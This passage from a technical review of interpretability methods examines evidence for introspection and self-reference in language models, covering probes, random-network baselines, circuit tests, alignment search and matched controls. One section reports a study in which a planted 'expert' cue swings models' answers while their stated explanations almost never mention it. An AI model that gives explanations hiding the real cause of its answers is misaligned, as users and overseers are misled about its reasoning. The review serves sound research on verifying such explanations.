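At some early layers, the model answered "yes" much more often to the first-person prompt than to the third-person one. The researchers first took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states, but came to doubt this because the third-person prompt was also much longer. When they wrote similarly long prompts about "yourself", the model said "yes" about as often as it had to the third-person prompt. A short prompt about another speaker produced far more "yes" answers than the long third-person prompt, though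 often still fewer than the first-person prompt. Some difference between the first and third person may remain, but most of the original gap came from a mismatch between the prompts.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, varied the source of the disturbance. In some trials, they left the activations alone and instead put an instruction in the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. If a model specifically detects changes to its activations, it should distinguish these trials from real injections. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could tell injections from undisturbed trials, but they often classified the instruction as an injection too. When given a third option, manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

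This suggests that the models are generally sensitive to unusual input or activity, but it doesn't show that they lack access to their own states. A person can notice an odd thought without knowing what caused it. Singh and colleagues therefore conclude only that a model's ability to tell injected trials from undisturbed ones is insufficient evidence of introspection. They also re-examined *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the initial word vectors did at least as well, so the task did not require access to later internal states.

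Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, argue for a richer introspective ability. They injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied any injection. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, reports of injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

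The model's answers also carried information about which of nine concepts the experimenters had injected: 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. If the nine concepts were equally common, perfect identification would require $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, so the answers with the document contained about a third of the possible information. A detector that registers only that something is wrong could not provide this much. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that injecting a concept also makes the model more likely to say the word for it, so the model could name the concept without recognising it as the content of an internal state. Their results fit this account. Stopping the injection before the answer began left detection largely unchanged, but for injections at later layers it made the model mention the right concept much less often.

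Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on what "I" refers to. The researcher inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's turn, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident, but was more likely to accept the word as intended if the concept of bread had been injected into the activations before it. Lindsey infers that the model checks its earlier internal states to decide whether an output was its own.

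The model may instead check whether "bread" fits the preceding context, which the injection has altered. It could make the same check for anyone's words. A matched control would have a character in a script say "bread" out of place, then ask the model whether the character meant to say it. If the injection made the model accept the character's "bread" as intended just as readily as its own, the check would not be specific to the model's own output.

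### A proposed direction for self-reference

The preprint *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) reports a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 that separates "self-referential" from descriptive processing. Dadfar derived the direction from a single word, "glint", in two kinds of text, generating ten of each. In one, the model examined its own processing and reported any "glints", or moments of activation. In the other, it described how light "glints" off a lake at sunrise. The direction is the average activation at "glint" in the self-examination texts minus the average in the lake texts.

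The direction almost completely separated 20 new prompts about the model's processing from 20 other prompts. Adding it to the activations also made Llama use more words such as "shimmer" and "pulse" when it examined itself, an increase of 0.59 standard deviations in 200 runs of the 70-billion-parameter version. Random directions did not have the same effect on the smaller version's style, so the direction influences how the model writes.

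It is much less clear that the direction represents self-reference. The two uses of "glint" also differ in subject and in whether the meaning is literal, and one is a noun while the other is a verb. The one unrelated prompt that scored as high as the self-examination prompts was about computer processors, which suggests that computing vocabulary plays a part. The lake passage controls for the word itself, but only a passage in which another AI or a fictional AI reports "glints" would control for the other differences.

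Dadfar's main evidence that Llama's words describe its internal state comes from 50 runs, in which the model used words such as "loop" and "recursive" more often when the size of its activations was more similar from one token to the next ($r = 0.44$). In 25 descriptive texts about roller coasters, knitting and other things with loops, these words were nine times as common, but the correlation was only 0.05. Frequent use of the words therefore doesn't produce the correlation by itself.

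But a significant correlation in one group and none in another do not establish that the two differ. The standard test converts each correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent and divides the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.44) - \operatorname{artanh}(0.05)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{50-3} + \frac{1}{25-3}}} \approx \frac{0.47 - 0.05}{0.26} \approx 1.6$$

A difference this large would arise by chance about 10 percent of the time. The word "pull", which the prompt used for each numbered step of the self-examination, also had a correlation of 0.40. The format may explain much of the result, because a run that settles into a repetitive list could have both steadier activations and more talk of loops.

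The evidence from a second model, Qwen 2.5-32B, is statistically stronger. The use of "mirror" and related words correlated at 0.62 with slow fluctuations in activation size when the model examined itself, and at −0.09 when it described lakes and polished metal. By the same test, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the control changes the subject matter and format as well as the grammatical person, and Dadfar did not extract or test a direction in Qwen. A better control would ask for a thousand numbered observations of what happens inside a fictional machine. The preprint offers good evidence of a direction that affects style in Llama, but weak evidence of a special mechanism for self-reference.

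### When misleading examples change the report

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, tests whether a model's reports track the internal state named in the question. The experimenters first added a vector for joy, anger, fear or calm to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded their answers. They then asked the unaltered models what they would say under one of these interventions, such as joy. Some prompts included example answers from a different intervention, such as anger.

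They measured whether the report $R$ shared more words with the wrong answer $Y_\sigma$ or the right one $Y_\tau$:

$$\Delta = S(R, Y_\sigma) - S(R, Y_\tau)$$

$S$ measures overlap in content words, so a positive value means the report is closer to the wrong answer. Each average covers 240 combinations of prompts and emotions.

| Model | No examples | Misleading examples | Actual answer under the named intervention |
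|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.025 | +0.030 | −0.957 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.022 | +0.044 | −0.751 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 | +0.114 | −0.900 |

The examples moved the reports towards the wrong emotion in all three models. The shift was small, about 14 percent of the distance from zero to the actual answer in Llama and less in the other two. When the model first had to correctly identify the examples as coming from the other intervention, the effect fell to about zero. The reports therefore depended partly on how the prompt presented the evidence.

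The study provides less evidence about whether models can report states they are in. The model that answered was not under the intervention, so it had no unusual state to detect and could only predict. The misleading examples also had little self-knowledge to displace, because the model's reports were already poor before the examples appeared. Its scores were barely below zero, whereas an accurate report would have scored close to the last column.

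The experiment would be more informative with a third-person version that used the same examples but asked how another model would answer under the intervention. If the examples shifted those answers as much as they shifted answers about "you", the model would be handling "you" like any other subject of a prediction. If they shifted answers about "you" less, and the prompts matched in wording and length, that would suggest the model draws on something it does not use for others.

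## Null models, scrambled controls and rival explanations that fit equally well

Researchers can test a rival explanation by altering the prompt, as when they change "you" to "another model". They can also keep the prompt and alter something else, such as the labels, the network's weights or the choice of attention heads. The altered version, called a null model, lacks the claimed mechanism but goes through the same analysis. If it gives nearly the same result, the original result is poor evidence for the mechanism.

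### Could the probe have learned any labels?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. High accuracy can suggest that the model represents the property. But if the activations identify each word, the probe might just memorise which words are nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe should be able to learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between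 the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{target}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units is nearly as accurate on random labels, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

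Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

In the pronoun fidelity task, a probe for stereotype would be especially prone to memorising labels because there are only 60 occupations. A control task could assign each occupation a random pronoun. If a probe learned these random labels as well as it learned the stereotypes, its accuracy on the stereotypes would show only that the activations identify the occupation.

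*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks with random labels don't resemble language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best solution to the control task is therefore a look-up table that guesses the most common label for any new word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective of the methods compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

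Researchers can avoid some of these problems by designing the random labels around a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning restore the right answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a successful state above a failed one. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so position cannot be the whole explanation.

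Researchers could apply a similar control to a probe for the technician's pronoun by shuffling the labels only among passages that share the same latest pronoun. A probe that beat this control would be detecting more than recency.

In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) reached accuracies between 0.9997 and 1.000, while controls with shuffled labels stayed at about 0.5. This rules out memorising by the probe, but even perfect selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the information, which may never affect its output.

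### Would the method find the same thing in an untrained network?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time linked parts of the salmon's brain to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis involved many tests, with no correction for the number that would come out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows a similar false positive in a BERT model with random weights. The experimenters gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether a review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5 percent threshold, as about one test in twenty does by chance. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove them.

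A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance from the same random network. This is possible because random layers still pass on much of the information about the words they receive, and a word such as "awful" reveals the sentiment. Chance is therefore too low a baseline for judging what a model has learned.

A better baseline is the score that the same method achieves on random networks. Let $T$ be the probe's score on the trained network, and $T_b$ its score on the $b$-th of $B$ networks with random weights. The probability of doing this well without any training is then estimated as

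$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In a larger test with 1,000 reviews, every layer of a trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but much of it was already present in the initial word vectors.

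A third experiment tested whether the model Pythia-160m represents where places are. Researchers kept its trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. A probe explained about 45 percent of the variation in location from the word vectors alone, and about 38 percent after the last random layer. The trained layers raised the figure slightly, and by the final layers their advantage over the random ones was statistically clear. The trained layers therefore deserve credit only for what they add to the word vectors.

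*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The studies of reference contain examples of each.

| Failure | Meaning | Example from studies of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, or on tests without proper correction | Dadfar's two correlations, of which only one was significant, although they did not differ significantly from each other |
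| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | Position alone, which predicted retrieval from long lists worse than a uniform guess |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Binding a pronoun to the technician, or repeating the first pronoun |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The number measures something other than what the claim is about | A similarity between probability distributions that reads like a share of behaviour explained |

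The random BERT result is subject to estimation error and to a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed, since a probe can predict sentiment accurately even if the network doesn't compute it. Random networks help expose such mismatches, but they cannot show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained model.

For the technician passage, a random network might be a weak control if the probe only had to detect that "they" occurs somewhere. Random attention heads still mix information from different positions, so traces of the word should reach the gap. A better target is whether "they" belongs to the technician or the customer, because a mixture of the passage's words does not determine that.

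Researchers can also randomise the tool they use to analyse a network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does this for sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, with only a few active at once. It compares fully trained autoencoders with versions that have some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. A feature labelled "pronoun" or "self" therefore needs better support than a good score on these measures.

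### Would other components do as well?

A circuit may perform a task well because its parts are the right ones, or because it contains enough of the model that almost any choice would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three ideals:

- Equivalence means that the circuit and the full model each score higher on about half of the inputs.
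- Independence means that once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains are unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality means that every edge matters more than edges picked at random. To get a comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from them.

Two of the circuits came from small transformers that researchers built to run a known program. The other four came from trained models and included the IOI circuit, which completes a sentence with the right name.

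| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names (IOI) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These tests are demanding. A circuit that scored even slightly lower than the model on every sentence would fail equivalence, because the test counts how often one beats the other. The failure on minimality is more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for choosing a later year, with little effect on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had found that every head in the IOI circuit mattered, but they tested whole heads rather than edges, and looked for any situation in which removing a head made a difference.

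The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges, probably because even a large random selection tends to miss something essential. Disabling it also did more damage than disabling a random circuit of the same size. So the circuit is far from an arbitrary part of GPT-2, although it is neither minimal nor complete.

However, damage alone is an unreliable measure. When Shi and colleagues disabled components by replacing their activations with those from a corrupted input, disabling the IOI circuit had a larger effect than disabling the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead.

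Comparing components with random ones is also a weak test of whether they are specific to one task. Many heads have little effect on any given task, so disabling a group of generally useful heads will do more damage than disabling a random group on almost any test. In OLMo-1B, for example, disabling 11 concept-level heads hurt the model's handling of pronouns far more than disabling 11 random heads. To show that the concept-level heads are special to pronouns, researchers would need to compare them with 11 other heads from the same layers that matter as much for predicting unrelated text. If disabling those heads hurt pronoun handling by a similar amount, general importance would be enough to explain the result.

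### A planted cue and a scrambled direction

Researchers rarely know the true cause of a model's answer, so methods for finding it are hard to judge. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) planted a cause and measured its effect independently. The aim was to find out whether a model explains its answer by reusing whatever produced it or by composing a plausible reason from the answer alone.

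Three models answered multiple-choice questions, each with a sentence such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, the sentence made the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen it, they seldom mentioned the expert.

| Model | Increase in choosing the named option | Explanations that mention the cue | Fit of the recovered cue ($R^2$) |
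|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75 percent | 0.938 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43 percent | 0.955 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43 percent | 0.972 |

An explanation can leave out the cue even if the cue influenced how the model wrote it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models with three methods, each with its own control. The cue named either option X or a different wrong option, but the model always had to explain answer X.

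One method looked for a few components that carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation. In one set of questions, the top components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random components of the same kind from the same layers. In an independent set the ratio was 1.85, below the study's preset threshold of 2. The method had found a higher ratio, 2.85, when a model was choosing its answer under another type of cue. But when the measurement covered the whole text instead of one position, that ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104 percent of the full effect.

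Another method copied activations from the run in which the model chose its answer into the run in which it explained the answer. This shifted the explanation measure by 0.194, but copying activations from a run with the other cue shifted it by 0.189. In a version with better-matched prompts, the difference between the two shifts was −0.0017, with a 95 percent interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whichever cue they carried, so the shift of 0.194 does not show that the explanation draws on information about the cue.

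The main method fitted a direction $v$ for each pair of cues in the residual stream. It could reconstruct the difference between cues very accurately on new questions, as the table shows. Eftekharizadeh then erased the part of the activation vector $h$ that lay along this direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The study measured how far erasing the cue direction moved the next-word probabilities at the start of the explanation, as a percentage of the effect of changing the cue in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, the result was 0.28 percent. Erasing a random direction that matched the overall spread of the activations had a smaller effect in all three repetitions. Many studies would conclude from this comparison alone that the model uses the cue direction.

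Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control. The study randomly relabelled the options for each question, fitted a direction to these scrambled labels by the same procedure, and erased that direction instead. Let $\Delta_{\text{cue}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ be the effects of the real and scrambled directions. The share of the effect that the control reproduces is

$$R = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{null}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{cue}}|}$$

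Passing required the upper end of the 95 percent interval for $R$ to be below 0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, $R$ was between 0.61 and 0.76, so most of the effect did not require the correct cue labels. Comparing against a random direction did not reveal this problem because the random direction matched the general shape of the activations but was not produced by the same procedure as the cue direction.

The two erasures were similar in size in that comparison, so a larger edit does not explain why the scrambled direction did so well. But the control may be too strict, because a scrambled direction still combines real differences between prompts with different cues and so may retain some information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh also notes that scrambling changes which pairs of options appear together in the fitted data. The result is a good reason to distrust the original evidence, but it does not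 show exactly how much of the effect is specific to the cue.

The other two models failed differently. Erasing the direction had no measurable effect in either. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the information along the direction with the other cue's had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of a real change.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed this replacement test. The effect was 0.00047, about 0.05 percent of a real change, and it met the criterion against both controls in all three repetitions. But the replacements along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one. A larger edit could produce a larger effect without being more specific. Eftekharizadeh still counted the result as a pass and reported the imbalance, since changing the criterion afterwards would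 have defeated the purpose of fixing it in advance.

Switching the cue also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer the model has to explain, so even a clean pass would not show whether the model was responding to the option named or to the agreement.

The fourth model also shows that a good fit is weak evidence of influence. Its $R^2$ was 0.941, almost the same as in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but the cue changed its answers less than half as often. Erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018, distinguishable from zero, in a preliminary set of questions, but this did not replicate in the final test, where the effect was −0.0006 and indistinguishable from zero.

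Eftekharizadeh's rule treats a failed control as "not established" rather than "absent". The model might still use the cue through another direction, at several positions at once, or in a form that no single direction captures. The choice of layer may also have mattered. The study picked the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, which was layer 2 or 3 in the models whose layer it reports. Information is often easiest to recover close to the words that supply it, but a model may use it much later.

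### Flexible alignments that fit random networks

Intervention methods can share some of the problems of probing, even though the researcher changes the model and observes what happens. In distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, the researcher also trains part of the intervention. If the intervention is flexible enough, it can perform some of the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

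DAS normally learns a rotation of the activations, which is a linear operation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible function instead. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such a function can align any algorithm with any network, so that every swap gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

The proof mainly assumes that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs, and that every layer can produce each possible output if set to the right state. A flexible function can then read the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the layer to a state that produces it. The proof also assumes that the network solves the task and has enough parts to match the algorithm's steps. It shows that such a function exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data.

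Sutter and colleagues therefore tried it on the names task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their proposed algorithm stores whether the repeated name came first or second and uses this to pick the other name. When the models' weights were random, a flexible function gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every size, although such models cannot do the task. After full training, IIA was lower in the two smallest models. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible function aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

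With a linear map, IIA was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. This is reassuring for studies that use ordinary DAS, such as the one on pronoun fidelity. But restricting the map to linear functions assumes that models store information linearly, and some models seem to store certain information nonlinearly. Researchers who allow nonlinear maps may find more, but they have no principled way to tell how much of it the map itself contributed.

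The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* applies three controls to ordinary DAS. It repeats the experiment by Geiger and colleagues in which BERT judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Condition | IIA |
|---|---|
| Trained BERT, proposed algorithm | 0.95 |
| BERT with random weights | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Trained BERT, scrambled answers | 0.51 |
| Trained BERT, random variables in place of the real ones | 0.50 |

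Guessing would give about 0.50, so DAS found no structure where there was none. IIA also fell step by step as randomisation extended down from the top of the network. Randomising only the final classifier hardly affected it, but randomising the last layer as well reduced it to 0.68.

These results come from a single task, and the author acknowledges that the wrong algorithms were obviously wrong. In studies of reference, the rival algorithms are plausible and often give the same answers. A rotation trained for group binding might pass all three controls and still capture the rule that repeats the first pronoun.

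### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

Even a linear patch can produce the expected answer by a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, illustrates this with a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and adds them up with different weights:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

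The output is always $x$, and only $h_3$ carries it. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, so its pathway is dormant.

Suppose that the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. If we patch along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the new hidden values are

$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + \big[v \cdot (4, 0, 4)\big]\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

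The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had replaced the input. But the patch used the information in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$ and left $h_3$ unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small. Patching one direction inside an MLP seemed to control which position the model treated as holding the correct name, although Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should be common, because an MLP's inner layer has many directions that don't affect its output. They also found a direction in the residual stream that encodes the same information, and confirmed with further experiments that the model uses it. They think patching the residual stream is less likely to mislead researchers.

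Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by keeping only the part that affects later layers and patching again. If the effect shrinks a lot, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to $h_3$, which does carry the information. The part of $h_3$ that affects later layers is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would wrongly count $h_3$ as illusory.

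This counterexample depends on the length of the readable part. According to Wu and colleagues, the original code rescales that part to length 1, which they expect to make the apparent illusion larger. But with their numbers, the rescaled patch gives an output of 5, the full effect. The misleading direction also gives the full effect when its readable part is rescaled, because this small network has only one direction that later computation can read. The toy example therefore cannot show whether the test works in a real model.

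Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The MLP patches produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the patches changed the difference between the two names' logits, which can shift a lot without changing the answer.

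The dispute is partly about what a successful patch is meant to show. Wu and colleagues regard a direction's ability to control the output as a fact about the network, whatever route the effect takes. But claims about reference are usually about how the model finds the right name in an ordinary sentence, and a direction that works only by switching on a dormant pathway is not evidence for such a claim.

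### When several circuits fit equally well

Controls can rule out explanations that fit no better than chance or a scrambled version, but they don't help when a model has several ways to reach the same answer. For example, when Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that usually do the copying in GPT-2 on the names task, backup heads took over.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to a network with two internal parts, A and B. Both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both gives the right output every time, so all three are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B, and no general preference for simplicity can break it because the two parts are interchangeable.

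A different intervention can tell these circuits apart. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1. A circuit containing only B would output 0, so A must matter too. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving only the circuit with both parts. The right intervention is obvious in this network, but in a large model redundant parts may have an effect only in certain contexts, and finding the right intervention is an open problem.

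Exhaustive searches suggest that rival explanations often fit equally well, at least in small networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the results of Méloux and colleagues in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, who searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many circuits remained after the researchers required both faithfulness and minimality. When they instead chose an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network, several incompatible algorithms could fit.

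Even if a circuit search finds different heads for two tasks, those heads may not be special to either one. Suppose a model can do both the names task and the colours task with either head A or head B. A search for the smallest circuit might return A for names and B for colours. The circuits would share no heads, and each head would look specific to its task, although both heads serve both tasks.

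The claim that two tasks share heads is also weaker if several circuits fit each task equally well. Suppose the names task can use either head A or head B, while the colours task can use either B or C. If the search returns B both times, the circuits look identical, with an intersection over union (IoU) of 1. Any other combination gives an IoU of 0. Counting every usable head gives the correct value of 1/3, because the tasks share one head out of three. Li and Subramani found that two search methods disagreed on the same task, which could be partly because the methods chose different heads that work equally well.

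Repeating the search with different data, random seeds and methods would show which heads appear every time and which are replaceable, but not which tasks each replaceable head serves. To learn that, researchers have to disable heads together. In the example where both tasks can use A or B, disabling either head alone harms neither task, but disabling both heads breaks both tasks. In the example where the names task can use A or B and the colours task can use B or C, disabling A and B breaks only the names task, and disabling B and C breaks only the colours task.

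Such tests quickly come to require a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but these form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Even groups of three may be too small, since the backup heads can replace all three name movers.

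## Criteria for a nontrivial finding

Researchers cannot disable every combination of heads, so they have to decide which tests a claim must pass before they accept it. A finding about reference is nontrivial if it shows more than that the model can do the task. It should predict something that a simpler account does not, hold up against a matched control, and apply beyond the original prompts and model. Researchers should claim no more than they measured, and the finding should add to what they could learn from methods that take less work. Each of these criteria has counterexamples, so researchers cannot use any one of them alone to decide whether a finding is nontrivial.

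### Predictions that a simpler account does not make

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers describe trained models in great detail but rarely say in advance what they expect to find. The paper uses a prediction by Charles Darwin to make this point. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lay at the end of a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and he predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found one more than four decades later.

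Some studies of reference meet this standard. For example, the lookback account of belief tracking predicted that a patch would make the model answer "beer", although that was not the correct answer for either of the two stories.

A successful prediction of this kind supports the algorithm, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is specific to beliefs, because the same account would predict the same switch in a story about shelves and boxes. The predictions also have to cover what happens when researchers intervene, not just the model's ordinary answers, because two different mechanisms can give identical answers to every passage.

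*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter version, in which an account must match the model at every step. An account of the technician passage might have three steps: link each pronoun to a person, look up the technician's pronoun, and write it in the gap. To test the account, researchers need a function $\alpha$ that translates the model's activations into the account's terms, such as "technician: they", and a function $\gamma$ that translates those terms back into activations. They can then check four axioms.

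| | For each step alone | For all steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| The account gives the same intermediate result as the model | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Putting the account's result into the model leaves its output unchanged | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each axiom allows an error rate $\varepsilon$. If $t_{\le i}(x)$ is the model's activation after part $i$ on input $x$, and $h_i$ is step $i$ of the account, component equivalence requires

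$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_{\le i}(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(t_{\le i-1}(x)))\big] \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

The right-hand column of the table is necessary because small errors can add up. If each step is wrong on 4 percent of inputs, five steps together may be wrong on as many as 20 percent, and 25 steps may be wrong on all of them. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a network that does modular addition tested the steps separately but not in sequence.

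Researchers estimate $\varepsilon$ by counting violations on test inputs and computing a confidence interval for the true rate. Even with no violations in 200 inputs, the 95 percent interval extends to 1.8 percent.

These tests compare intermediate results directly, whereas interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares only outputs, so they could help separate binding from the rule that repeats the first pronoun. But $\alpha$ is a kind of probe, so it might read information that the model never uses, and a very flexible $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ might do some of the computation itself. Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Their two case studies used small networks, each trained on a single mathematical or logical task. In a language model, an account could satisfy all four axioms on passages about technicians even if the model also uses the machinery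 it describes for boxes.

### A matched control, worked through

In a hypothetical example, researchers suspect that a group of attention heads is specific to self-reference. They test a model on 200 questions about itself and 200 matched questions about another AI, then ablate the heads and repeat both tests. Accuracy on the questions about itself falls from 92 to 60 percent. Without the questions about the other AI, this drop would look like strong evidence for a self-reference mechanism.

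What matters is how much more accuracy falls in the first person than in the third:

$$D = (p_1 - p_1') - (p_3 - p_3')$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_3$ are the first- and third-person accuracies before the ablation, and $p_1'$ and $p_3'$ are those afterwards. If we treat the four measurements as independent, with $n = 200$ questions in each, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_1'(1-p_1') + p_3(1-p_3) + p_3'(1-p_3')}{n}}$$

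The table shows two possible results.

| Third-person accuracy | First-person drop | Third-person drop | $D$ | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 93 to 62 percent | 32 points | 31 points | 1 point | 5.5 | −10 to 12 |
| Falls from 93 to 90 percent | 32 points | 3 points | 29 points | 4.8 | 20 to 38 |

If third-person accuracy falls to 62 percent, the heads matter for both kinds of question, and the experiment gives no evidence of a mechanism specific to self-reference. The interval is wide, though, so the heads could still contribute up to about 12 points more to first-person answers. With 800 questions per condition, the standard error would halve to about 2.8, and the researchers could detect a smaller difference. They could also compare each question's results before and after the ablation, which would usually make the estimate more precise.

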